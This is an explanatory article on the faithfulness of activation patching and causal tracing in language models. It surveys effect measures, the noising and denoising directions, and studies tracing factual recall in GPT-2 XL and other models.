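# Faithfulness of causal attributions for language model outputs when the input is corrupted

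## How corrupting an input reveals what an answer depends on

A causal attribution for a language model is a set of scores for how much each piece of the input, or each part of the network, contributed to one output. Researchers get the scores by damaging the input until the model's answer fails, putting undamaged pieces back one at a time, and recording which pieces bring the answer back. They can also do the reverse, looking for the piece whose damage makes a good answer fail. The scores explain an output only if they are faithful, meaning they accurately describe how the model computed its answer.

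The method requires access to the network's internals and many runs, so most of the work uses small models with public weights. GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, is used most often. Its smallest version has 117 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and its largest, GPT-2 XL, has about 1.5 billion. Both are much smaller than today's commercial systems, so findings about them may not apply to those systems.

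### Tokens, layers and components

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", for example, a good model gives "Paris" a high probability. The model first converts each input token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, or vector, that represents the token. This vector then passes through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 small and 48 in GPT-2 XL. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the vector as a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream, because each part of a layer reads from it and adds its output to it.

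Two kinds of part do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions. At the position of "in", for example, a head gives a weight to each token so far, gathers information mainly from the tokens with high weights, and adds what it gathered to the vector at "in". An MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer) works on one position at a time and transforms what is already there. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the whole step as

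h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where h(i, l) is the state at token i after layer l, a is what attention adds and m is what the MLP layer adds. The model is then a grid, with tokens along one side and layers along the other, and an experimenter can read or overwrite any cell. A prompt of ten tokens gives GPT-2 XL 480 such states. "Component" will serve for anything in the grid that one can measure or replace, whether a whole state at one token, a single attention head or an MLP layer.

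After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Information the model computes from "Eiffel Tower" can therefore affect the answer only if it reaches the final position.

### The clean, corrupted and patched runs

Many researchers have looked for information such as "Paris" in the grid by training a small classifier to read a property off the model's internal states. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that a state may hold the information by coincidence, without the model ever using it. The paper instead uses a method from medical and social statistics. Suppose a drug causes headaches, the headaches lead patients to take aspirin, and the aspirin has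 its own effect on the disease. The method separates the effect that runs through the aspirin, the mediator, from the rest of the drug's effect. The paper treats the internal parts of GPT-2 as mediators between input and output.

Corrupting an input to see what an answer depends on relies on a counterfactual idea of cause, which Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, trace to the philosopher David Lewis. Under this idea, one event depends on another if it happens when the other happens and would not have happened otherwise. An experimenter can observe both cases in a model by running it on the same sentence with and without the change and comparing the results. This is impossible in medicine, because the same patient cannot both take and not take the drug.

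The standard procedure is activation patching. An activation is the set of numbers that a component outputs during a run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs. In the clean run, the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter stores its activations. In the corrupted run, the model receives an altered prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and its answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome". In the patched run, the model receives the corrupted prompt again, but the experimenter replaces one component's activation with the stored one from the clean run and lets the model compute everything after that point as usual. If the answer returns to "Paris", the component carried something that the answer depends on. Repeating the patched run for every component produces a map of scores across the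 network.

There are two common ways to corrupt an input. Meng and colleagues add random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject, here "The Eiffel Tower", with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. They call the resulting procedure causal tracing. Token replacement instead replaces the key tokens with the same number of other tokens, so that a different answer becomes correct. Matching the number of tokens keeps the two prompts aligned position by position, which matters when copying an activation from one into the other.

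### Total, indirect and normalised effects

Take the probability of "Paris" as the thing to measure, and suppose it is 0.60 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.35 in a run on the corrupted prompt with one component restored. (The figures are invented.) The total effect is what the corruption did to the output:

total effect = clean − corrupted = 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50

The indirect effect is how much of the output came back through the one component:

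indirect effect = patched − corrupted = 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25

Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect gives a normalised effect of 0.5, which is easier to compare between prompts. Zero means the patch had no effect, and one means it fully restored the clean output. The value can also be negative, if the patch moves the output further from the clean one, or above one, if the patch moves the output past it.

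The normalised effects of different components need not add up to one, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that a component accounts for half of the total effect. A component late in the network has already received the results of the layers before it, so restoring it restores their contribution as well. In the extreme case, restoring the state at the final position after the last layer always gives a normalised effect of exactly one, for any prompt and any fact, because the model computes its output from that state alone. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes such a state as completely mediating the change from one input to the other. A high score is therefore informative only where the architecture alone does not guarantee it.

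One prompt is rarely enough, so researchers measure a component's indirect effect on many prompts and report the mean, called the average indirect effect. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat this mean as a statistical estimate. The effect for one fixed prompt and one fixed corruption is an exact, reproducible number, but the mean varies with the sample of prompts and corruptions. It estimates the expected effect over all the prompts and corruptions of interest, which nobody observes directly.

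The result also depends on whether the effects are normalised before or after averaging. Suppose the example includes a second prompt, with a total effect of 0.10 and an indirect effect of 0.01. The mean of the two normalised effects, 0.5 and 0.1, is 0.3. Averaging first and then dividing gives 0.13 / 0.30, or about 0.43, because the prompt with the larger total effect gets more weight.

The term "indirect effect" has two meanings in this literature. Here it covers everything that passes from the input through the component to the output, by whatever route it leaves the component. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) instead measures effects from the component onward. The direct effect is then what a component's output contributes straight to the final state, and the indirect effect is only the part that works by changing what later layers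 do. Ferrando and colleagues use the terms in this second way when they discuss routes through the network. Readers who compare indirect effects across papers should check which meaning each paper uses.

### Probability, logit difference and KL divergence

Logit difference and KL divergence are alternatives to probability for measuring the output. The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Paris" minus "Rome". Raising e to the power of this difference gives the ratio of the two probabilities. For sentences that GPT-2 has to complete with one of two names, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average logit difference of about 3.5, which corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares the entire output distribution with that of the clean run. It sums, over all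 tokens, the token's clean probability times the logarithm of the ratio between that probability and its probability in the run being compared. Identical distributions give zero. With this measure, the patching effect is the amount by which the patch reduces the divergence.

These measures can disagree about the same three runs. Suppose, for simplicity, that "Paris" and "Rome" share all the probability between them in the example above. Then the arithmetic comes out like this:

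| Measure | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Paris" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Logit difference | 0.41 | −2.20 | −0.62 | 0.61 |
| KL divergence from the clean run | 0 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.83 |

The model is the same in every row. In their practical guide *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer the logit difference in most cases. Components add their outputs to a running sum, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of that sum, so a component that makes a fixed contribution gets roughly the same score whatever the other components contribute. But they estimate that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

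The logit difference can mislead because it rises either when the logit for "Paris" rises or when the logit for "Rome" falls, and in the corrupted run "Rome" is usually the top answer. A patch that only disrupts the model lowers the "Rome" logit and can look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual logits as well. They are wary of using all-or-nothing measures such as accuracy in exploratory work, because when many components each contribute a little, these measures attribute the change to whichever one happens to flip the answer. KL divergence doesn't require choosing a wrong answer in advance, but it also picks up changes in the output unrelated to the fact in question.

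### Restoring in a corrupted run, corrupting in a clean run

So far the patches have all gone from the clean run into the corrupted one. It is just as easy to patch in the other direction, by running the model on the clean prompt, inserting one activation from the corrupted run, and checking whether the model still gives its original answer. Vig and colleagues did this by keeping "The nurse said that" as the input and giving one component the value it would have had if the sentence had been about a man. Méloux and colleagues also use this direction to define their indirect effect, which is the patched output minus the clean output, so a component gets a negative score if corrupting it hurts the answer.

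Heimersheim and Nanda call the two directions denoising and noising. The names are a little unfortunate, because neither requires noise, and Meng and colleagues' noise-based tracing is a form of denoising. "Restoring" and "corrupting" are clearer. Restoring a component tests whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back, and corrupting it tests whether it is necessary to keep the answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy example to show why the two can produce different maps. Suppose two components, A and B, feed a third, C, and only C affects the output directly. A and B form an AND if C needs both, and an OR if either is enough.

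| Patch | A and B joined by AND | A and B joined by OR |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A alone in a corrupted run | Answer stays wrong, because B is still corrupted | Answer returns |
| Corrupt A alone in a clean run | Answer fails | Answer survives, because B is still clean |

Restoring one component at a time therefore finds the members of an OR but misses the members of an AND, while corrupting one at a time does the reverse. Both methods find C. A researcher who uses only one method can wrongly conclude that A plays no part in the answer.

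The guide also works through an example in which a toy model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer that responds to "Nobel" and "Peace" together raises the score of "Prize". Corrupting identifies the head, the neuron and both embeddings, while restoring identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head's output doesn't help while "Peace" is still a random word, but restoring the neuron does, because its restored value was computed from clean inputs.

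In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such structures in GPT-2 small. Their main task was indirect object identification, a standard exercise in which the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They classed connections between components as AND if only corrupting found them, OR if only restoring found them, and ADDER if both did. In an ADDER, each input contributes its own share. They then removed connections to test these labels. In the OR group, removing one connection into a component changed the output little. In the AND group, removing one did about as much damage as removing two, while in the ADDER group removing two did much more damage than removing one.

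The labels also partly matched the components' functions. OR connections mostly came from components doing the same job, and AND connections from components doing different jobs. This evidence is tentative because the sorting depends on taking equally many connections from each direction, and a mismatch would put ADDER connections in the wrong group. Still, it suggests that the problem in the toy example also occurs outside toy examples.

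Backup heads are a well-known phenomenon similar to the OR case. When an experimenter disables certain attention heads in the name-completion task, others that were nearly inactive take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research finding that this makes up for about 70 per cent of the original component's contribution. The original component then looks less important than it was, but its effect is usually still detectable because the remaining 30 per cent can be large.

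### Every score is relative to a contrast

Heimersheim and Nanda point out in their guide that a patching score depends on which two prompts the experimenter compared. For example, patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that handle which landmark is named. Patching between the Colosseum prompt and its Italian translation locates the parts that handle which language the prompt is in, but may miss the parts that recall the fact, because both versions use them. If both prompts name the same landmark but one asks for its city and the other for its country, patching locates the parts that select which attribute to recall.

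The patch transfers only what differs between the two runs. If a component has the same activation on both prompts, swapping one activation for the other changes nothing and the component scores zero. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of comparing a prompt about Angela Merkel with one about Joe Biden, each asking which country the person leads. Components that distinguish Merkel from Biden will have nonzero scores, but those that recognise a political leader or make the answer a country will score zero, even if the model would fail without them. A zero is therefore weak evidence that a component is irrelevant. Narrow contrasts are better for exploring, because a positive result then has a specific meaning, and broad ones are better for testing whether a proposed mechanism is complete.

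With Gaussian noise, the contrast is harder to describe because the corrupted run contains embeddings that correspond to no word instead of a second landmark. Such an input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's response may not reflect its normal operation. Ferrando and colleagues raise this concern about noise and about replacing activations with zeros. Zhang and Nanda found that switching from noise to token replacement can change the map considerably.

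### Three claims that share the word "faithful"

Faithfulness is usually defined as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, following Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They worry about explanations that sound right but have little to do with how the model reached its prediction. A judge who is shown such an explanation for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend would be better off with none.

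Testing whether explanations help people also doesn't show whether they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights, make better decisions and rate the system well, even though the highlights are designed to have no connection with the model's reasoning. They argue that human judgement measures plausibility. Anyone who could tell by inspection that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

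Stability is how little an attribution changes when the input, the data sample, the corruption or the settings change slightly. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many researchers link stability to faithfulness by assuming that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation that differs between two such cases must be unfaithful. They present this as a working assumption of the field and don't judge its merits. A stable attribution isn't necessarily faithful, since a method that always gave the whole score to the first token would be perfectly stable and nearly always wrong.

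They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simplifies, so someone can always find an input on which it fails, and collecting more counterexamples does not help a user judge when a method is good enough. They would rather measure faithfulness by degree, for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input space.

In the research on corrupted inputs, "faithful" covers at least three claims, and evidence for one does not automatically carry over to the others.

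Some authors call an attribution faithful if its scores predict the effects of interventions. If an attribution ranks "Eiffel" highest, then deleting "Eiffel" should change the answer more than deleting "is". Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, recommends removing the high-scoring tokens and checking whether the output changes more than when low-scoring ones are removed. A patching score is itself the measured result of an intervention, so it is correct by construction for that intervention on that prompt. It may or may not predict other results, such as those of a different corruption, of patching in the other direction, or of changing the model's weights at the high-scoring location.

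Others apply the word "faithful" to a circuit, a subset of components and connections thought to carry out one behaviour. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's output when activations from corrupted runs replace everything outside it. Méloux and colleagues measure a circuit's failure rate as the share of inputs on which its answer differs from the model's. A circuit can score very well on this test yet omit part of the mechanism. If two parallel paths form an OR, a circuit with only one of them reproduces the answer perfectly. Chen and colleagues therefore test completeness separately, by removing the circuit from the model and checking that the behaviour breaks down. In the OR case the behaviour would persist, because the omitted path is still in the model.

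The last claim concerns explanations in words. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss systems in which a separate component, trained on explanations written by people, produces a text to accompany the model's decision. This training rewards text that resembles a good human explanation, but it does not guarantee that the text is faithful. The same problem arises when one model writes both the answer and the explanation. Suppose it answers "Paris" and adds that the Eiffel Tower is a famous French landmark. The sentence is true, but it would be an unfaithful explanation if the model had used nothing about France to compute "Paris". A map of the components behind "Paris" is not enough by itself to show whether the explanation is faithful, because the model produced the explanation's words in later runs, each with its own computation.

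## Tracing facts in GPT-2 XL by adding noise to the subject

Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing to find out where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They describe a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle", the Space Needle is the subject, Seattle is the object, and the words between them express the relation. The prompt stops before the object, which the model has to supply. They add noise only to the subject's tokens, so they are looking for the parts of the network that carry the information the model needs about the subject.

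### Choosing the facts and adding the noise

The facts come from CounterFact, a dataset that the same researchers built to test edits to a model's knowledge. They let GPT-2 XL continue each prompt, always taking the most probable next token, and kept the text if the model named the correct object before any other capitalised word. They then cut each text just before the object and drew 1,000 at random. The sample therefore contains only facts that the model gets right, although the correct token had an average probability of just 27.0 per cent.

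For the corrupted run, the researchers added Gaussian noise at three standard deviations to every subject token. The rest of the prompt stayed intact, so the model could still use it to predict a place. A single draw of noise might be unusually harmful or harmless, so they used ten draws for each prompt. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the correct token to 8.47 per cent. The paper reports an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

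### Restoring one state at a time

Meng and colleagues kept the noise on the subject and restored one clean state at a time, for every token and every layer. A ten-token prompt with ten draws of noise requires 4,800 patched runs. They averaged the results by the token's role, such as the last token of the subject or the last token of the prompt, because prompts differ in length.

The averages were high in two regions. One, which they call the late site, is at the last token of the prompt in the last layers. This did not surprise them, because the model's prediction comes from there. The other, the early site, is at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, and they present it as a discovery. Its effect peaked at layer 15 (counting from 0), where restoring a single state raised the probability of the correct token by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the total effect.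 This number does not quite match the paper's appendix, which puts the average restored probability at this layer at 15.0 per cent. That would make the effect about 6.5 points.

GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so a state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. When the subject comes before the relation, as in the Space Needle prompt, the state at the early site cannot depend on the property requested later in the prompt, so whatever the model computes there must be about the Space Needle in general.

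### Separating the MLP layers from attention

A state contains everything that earlier layers have added to it, so restoring one does not show whether the effect came from MLP layers or attention. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the outputs of each separately. Restoring a single output had almost no effect, which suggested to them that the decisive information builds up over many layers. They then restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at once, from four below a chosen layer to five above it. The width of this window affects the height of the peaks, and researchers choose different widths. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), for example, uses five layers by default.

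| Component restored | Place | Average indirect effect (percentage points) | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 | 47% |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 | 9% |
| Ten attention outputs | Last token of the prompt, around layer 32 | about 8.0 | 43% |

The paper reports the last effect as a restored probability of 16.5 per cent. Subtracting the corrupted probability of 8.47 per cent gives an effect of about 8.0 points. The MLP layers therefore had about four times the effect of attention at the early site, while attention had the larger effect at the late site. At both sites, the 95 per cent confidence intervals separated the peaks from their surroundings.

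Picking the best window for each text gives larger effects than averaging at a fixed place. Restoring the best MLP window raised the correct token's probability to an average of 23.6 per cent, close to the 27.0 per cent on clean input. Some of the gain over the fixed-place average is automatic, because the maximum of many noisy measurements is always higher than their mean, and some arises because the best place varies between facts.

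A further experiment tested whether the states at the early site have their effect through the MLP layers above them. Meng and colleagues again inserted a clean state at the last subject token, but this time they froze all the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values, so that the clean state could not influence them. The effect disappeared for states in the lowest layers, so it must have depended on those MLP layers. It hardly changed for states higher up, presumably because they already contained the MLP layers' contribution. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such transition. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the middle MLP layers do something necessary, since the window results show only that restoring them helps.

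### The conclusion about where the model recalls facts

From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network receive a vector that encodes the subject and output properties of the subject that the model memorised in training. In their account, these outputs accumulate in the running sum at the last subject token, and attention in the higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt, where the model turns it into a prediction. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact. They then tested the proposal by editing the weights of a single MLP layer, though whether tracing identifies the best layer to edit is a separate question.

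The measurements support part of this. They show that information about the subject passes through the middle MLP layers at its last token, and that restoring it there is enough to recover a good part of the answer's probability. They do not show directly that the weights of those layers store the fact, because no traced run changed any weights. They also do not separate recalling a fact from recognising a name, because noise on "Space Needle" destroys both the subject's identity and the information the model would use to recall facts about it. The probability of "Seattle" would rise if the restored MLP outputs contained "Seattle", but also if they contained only enough to identify the Space Needle and the recall happened afterwards.

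Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, reject the storage claim more firmly. They argue that MLP weights hold "token expression patterns", which govern what words the model produces but do not amount to knowledge. When they traced grammatical phenomena with the same method, they could not distinguish an early site from a late one. They add that many factual prompts also lack this distinction, so they do not attribute its absence to a difference between facts and grammar.

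### The robustness checks in the paper

The early site might be an artefact of where the noise stops. The last subject token is also the last corrupted token, so a peak there could mark the border between corrupted and uncorrupted input. To test this, Meng and colleagues also corrupted the token after the subject. If the border explained the peak, the peak should have moved one token to the right. It stayed at the last subject token, which is good evidence against the border explanation, and the MLP layers still dominated there. The effects were somewhat smaller, which they attributed to the model losing some of its ability to read the relation.

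They also varied the noise. When its standard deviation equaled that of the embeddings, instead of being three times as large, the total effect was very small. This left little to restore, so the indirect effects were hard to see. Uniform noise between minus three and plus three standard deviations worked, but less strongly, as expected, since its standard deviation is only about 1.7 times that of the embeddings. Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as real token embeddings produced total effects large enough for tracing, though smaller than in the main experiment. The paper describes the method as robust to the choice of noise, and the results support this for noise above a certain strength.

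Meng and colleagues also compared tracing with integrated gradients, which scores components by how sensitive the output is to them. On the same example facts, the integrated-gradients maps were scattered and did not highlight the last subject token or the middle MLP layers. Meng and colleagues conclude that tracing is more informative. But a disagreement between two methods does not show which is right, and a tidier map is not necessarily more faithful. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the comparison is about plausibility.

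They also traced four other models, from GPT-2 Medium with 334 million parameters to GPT-NeoX with 20 billion, adjusting the noise for the larger ones to suit the size of their embeddings. All four had the early MLP site, though it peaked at different layers. In GPT-NeoX and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, attention in the first layers at the last subject token also had a clear effect.

All of these checks share a basic design and leave some obvious alternatives untested. They always corrupt the subject with random noise and never replace it with another landmark. Even noise matched to the distribution of embeddings will almost never produce a real token's embedding, because those embeddings are a finite set of points. The output measure is always the probability of the correct token, never logit difference or KL divergence. The patches only restore activations, so the paper doesn't test whether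 corrupting the early site alone would stop the model from answering correctly. It reports results for restoring one layer's output and for restoring ten, but for no window width in between.

### Early attention in other models

The meaning of the early attention effect in GPT-J is disputed. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up to the original work, repeated the freezing experiment on GPT-J and found that freezing attention at the last subject token did not shift the curve of effects. The paper therefore suggests that early attention combines the tokens of a name and is not decisive in recalling facts about the subject.

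Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, interpreted a similar pattern differently. They traced 17 models with Meng and colleagues' noise level, using 100 facts that the model had answered correctly. In most GPT models and in the LLaMA models, the early MLP layers had the largest effect at the last subject token. In the Qwen models, early attention also had a large effect. Its effect was larger than that of the MLP layers in the two 1.5-billion-parameter models they feature, one Qwen and one derived from it. The models that DeepSeek derived from Qwen showed the same pattern as Qwen, and the one it derived from LLaMA showed the same pattern as LLaMA.

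The freezing experiment did not confirm the importance of attention in Qwen. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, cutting off the attention layers where the effect was most concentrated reduced the average indirect effect by 8 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the MLP layers. Choe and colleagues suspected that information was bypassing the attention layers they had cut off, so they tried a harsher test. They set the updates from attention or from the MLP layers to zero over five consecutive layers, then counted how many of the 50 most probable next tokens were close in meaning to words associated with the subject on Wikipedia. Removing early attention now caused a large drop in this count in the Qwen models. They consider this test more reliable, but it measures whether the output is about the subject, not whether the model gives the correct object, and zeros are themselves an unusual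 input for the later layers. The result is also compatible with the name-assembly reading, because a model that could no longer put the subject's name together would fail the test as well.

Evidence from other kinds of models is also mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the early MLP site in all four models it traced, including two that do not generate text from left to right. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) used attribution patching, a faster approximation of activation patching, and found both the early and late sites in every language model it tested, but only the late site in LLaVA-style models, which add image input to an existing language model.

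### Multilingual models

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, extended tracing beyond English. They studied XGLM (7.5 billion parameters), EuroLLM (9 billion) and mT5 (3.7 billion), using facts in languages including Spanish, Turkish, Korean and Arabic. As in the original experiment, they added Gaussian noise at three standard deviations to the subject, averaged the results over ten draws, and used only facts that the model got right. This last condition left little data for some languages, and the researchers dropped such cases. XGLM, for example, answered 1,812 prompts correctly in English but only six in Japanese.

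The main change was to base their conclusions on the logit of the correct token instead of its probability, which they found exaggerated the effect of some tokens. In EuroLLM, for example, attention at the last subject token looked more important than the MLP layers at the last token of the prompt when measured by probability, but not when measured by the logit. A weakness of using a single logit is that raising every token's logit by the same amount raises the score without changing any probability. But they also traced GPT-2 XL with the logit, so their comparison with that model uses the same measure throughout.

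EuroLLM and mT5 both had an early MLP site at the last subject token. In mT5, the site extended over all the layers of the encoder, the half of the network that reads the input, and the first subject token mattered almost as much as the last. XGLM had no early MLP site, even for English. All three models had the late site, but MLP layers and attention both contributed strongly to it, whereas attention dominates in GPT-2 XL. Within each model, the pattern varied little between languages. Fierro and colleagues describe the early site as consistent across models, which overstates the result because XGLM lacks it.

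### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models replace each MLP layer with a set of smaller ones, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) traced two such models in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight per token, while Mixtral-8x7B has eight and uses two. They added noise to the subject at three times the standard deviation of the embedding matrix, but drew it only once per fact. They measured the logit difference between the true object and a chosen false one, such as "Virginia" against "Milan" for the location of a Virginia state road. For each model, they used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert, and another 128 to test the choice.

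They restored components only at the last token of the prompt, so their results concern the late site and don't show whether mixture-of-experts models have an early site.

In Qwen3, restoring the combined output of the experts at layer 44 of 48 raised the logit difference by 0.90 on the test facts. The noise had lowered it by about 5.7, so restoring the layer recovered roughly 16 per cent of the loss. One expert accounted for about half of this gain, clearly more than any other expert active in the layer. Inserting its contribution from a different fact did not help, which suggests that it carries information specific to the fact. Restoring this expert never made the correct object the model's top answer.

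In Mixtral, the chosen layer, 19 of 32, raised the logit difference by 0.46, and a nearby layer raised it slightly more. The selected expert recovered less of the layer's effect than the other active expert. Together, the two recovered the whole effect and outperformed randomly chosen pairs, so the effect came from the pair rather than from one expert. The study cannot establish why the results differ between models, because the models differ in training data and tokenisation as well as in the number of experts.

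Lu and colleagues also varied the strength of the noise while keeping the Qwen3 layer and expert fixed:

| Noise (multiple of the embeddings' standard deviation) | Loss of logit difference | Recovered by the expert | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.10 | 8% |
| 2 | 4.91 | 0.41 | 8% |
| 3 | 5.70 | 0.46 | 8% |
| 4 | 6.00 | 0.48 | 8% |

As in GPT-2 XL, weak noise leaves little to restore. The raw effect at the lowest noise setting is less than a quarter of the effect at three standard deviations. Dividing by the total effect removes nearly all of this difference, so the effect's share of the loss stayed almost the same as the noise changed. The estimate at the lowest setting is uncertain, and the table covers only one expert in one model.

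## Replacing the noise with another name

Zhang and Nanda traced facts in GPT-2 XL using both token replacement and the noise used by Meng and colleagues. The early site, the peak in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token, was much harder to see with token replacement.

### Paired facts and arithmetic

Token replacement needs prompts that come in pairs. From Meng and colleagues' datasets, Zhang and Nanda collected 145 pairs in which both prompts have the same number of tokens but different answers. One pair asks for the cities of the Eiffel Tower and the Kinkakuji Temple, another for the sports of Honus Wagner and Don Shula. Each prompt served once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. GPT-2 XL handles these facts fairly well, with a score of 49.0 per cent. (The paper's main text calls this an accuracy and its appendix calls it the average probability of the correct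 token.)

They restored the clean MLP outputs at the last subject token in windows of five neighbouring layers. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, much as Meng and colleagues had found. When they used another name instead of noise, the peak nearly vanished, whether they measured the probability of the right answer or the logit difference. Across the window widths they tried, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with another name.

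Noise leaves little in the network that favours any particular city, whereas after replacement the layers outside the window still carry information about the Kinkakuji Temple, which supports "Kyoto". The restored layers have to outweigh that information. This may explain part of the lower peak, although no experiment in the paper isolates the effect.

Zhang and Nanda say they do not call the noise results illusory or overly inflated. One reason is that noise doesn't always produce the sharper peak. They tested arithmetic in GPT-J, using prompts with two worked examples and a third calculation to complete. They kept only the prompts that the model answered correctly, corrupted the two numbers in the last calculation, and restored one MLP layer at a time at the end of the prompt. For addition and subtraction, replacement gave a peak up to four times as sharp as noise did. For multiplication,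 the two corruptions gave nearly the same result.

They conclude that the choice of corruption affects the map rather unpredictably. The arithmetic experiment also used a different model, restored a different token position and used no windows, so it does not show which difference reversed the order.

### Indirect object identification

Zhang and Nanda studied what noise does inside a model by using the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, whose mechanism researchers already knew in some detail. In "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the right answer is "Mary", and the subject's name, "John", occurs twice. The task is convenient because the answer is a single token and a template can generate any number of sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small is right 79.7 per cent of the time.

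Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained this behaviour with a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Four of the classes matter here:

- Duplicate-token heads work at the second "John". They attend to the first one and signal that the name is a repeat.
- S-Inhibition heads (S for subject) steer the later heads away from the repeated name.
- Name movers work at the end of the prompt and copy the name they attend to into the answer.
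- Negative name movers do the opposite and lower the score of the right name.

Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John", either by replacing it with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, or by adding noise to its embedding. They then restored one head at a time and averaged each head's effect over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean across all heads.

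Every head detected with noise or replacement belonged to the known circuit, but the two lists differed. With probability as the measure, only noise revealed a duplicate-token head, and only replacement revealed an S-Inhibition head and a name mover. With logit difference, the duplicate-token head was the only disagreement. Neither corruption came close to recovering the whole circuit.

In two other tasks, how much the corruption mattered seemed to depend on the task. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. Measured by probability, replacement revealed three heads that contribute to the answer and noise revealed seven, with only two in common. The replacement results agreed much better with earlier work on this task. But in a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, both corruptions revealed the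 two heads known to move the answer into place, whichever measure was used. A poor choice of corruption may still reveal the strongest components while missing weaker ones.

### Whether noise breaks the mechanism

A noisy embedding is out-of-distribution, so training did not determine how the later layers should respond to it. If the noise disturbs those layers as well as hiding the name, a patching score no longer measures only where information about the name travels. Zhang and Nanda consider this a fundamental concern and looked for signs of it in the name-completion task.

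One sign came from a duplicate-token head in the first layer, which helps with the task on ordinary prompts but appeared to hurt the answer when restored under noise. On clean prompts, it attends from the second "John" to the first, but under noise this pattern largely disappeared. The head reads the noisy embedding directly, so it is among the parts that noise should affect most.

They also measured where the name movers attend. On clean prompts, these heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacing the name preserved this pattern with the two names swapped, as it should, since the corrupted sentence is an ordinary sentence with the other answer. Under noise, the weight on the right name fell to 0.26, and the wrong name received 0.21.

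A working name mover would also divide its attention if it had no information about which name was the repeat, so this split does not prove that anything is broken. Zhang and Nanda got stronger evidence by putting that information back. They restored the S-Inhibition heads, which largely control the name movers. On a scale where one means full recovery, the logit difference returned to 1.04 after replacement but only to 0.49 after noise. The name movers' attention pattern also nearly recovered after replacement but failed to recover after noise. If noise had only removed the signal that the S-Inhibition heads carry, restoring them should have worked about equally well in both cases. Zhang and Nanda suspect that other corrupted information still reaches the name movers.

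They call this evidence tentative. It comes from one task in GPT-2 small, and it does not show that a disturbed mechanism causes the peak in GPT-2 XL's recall of facts.

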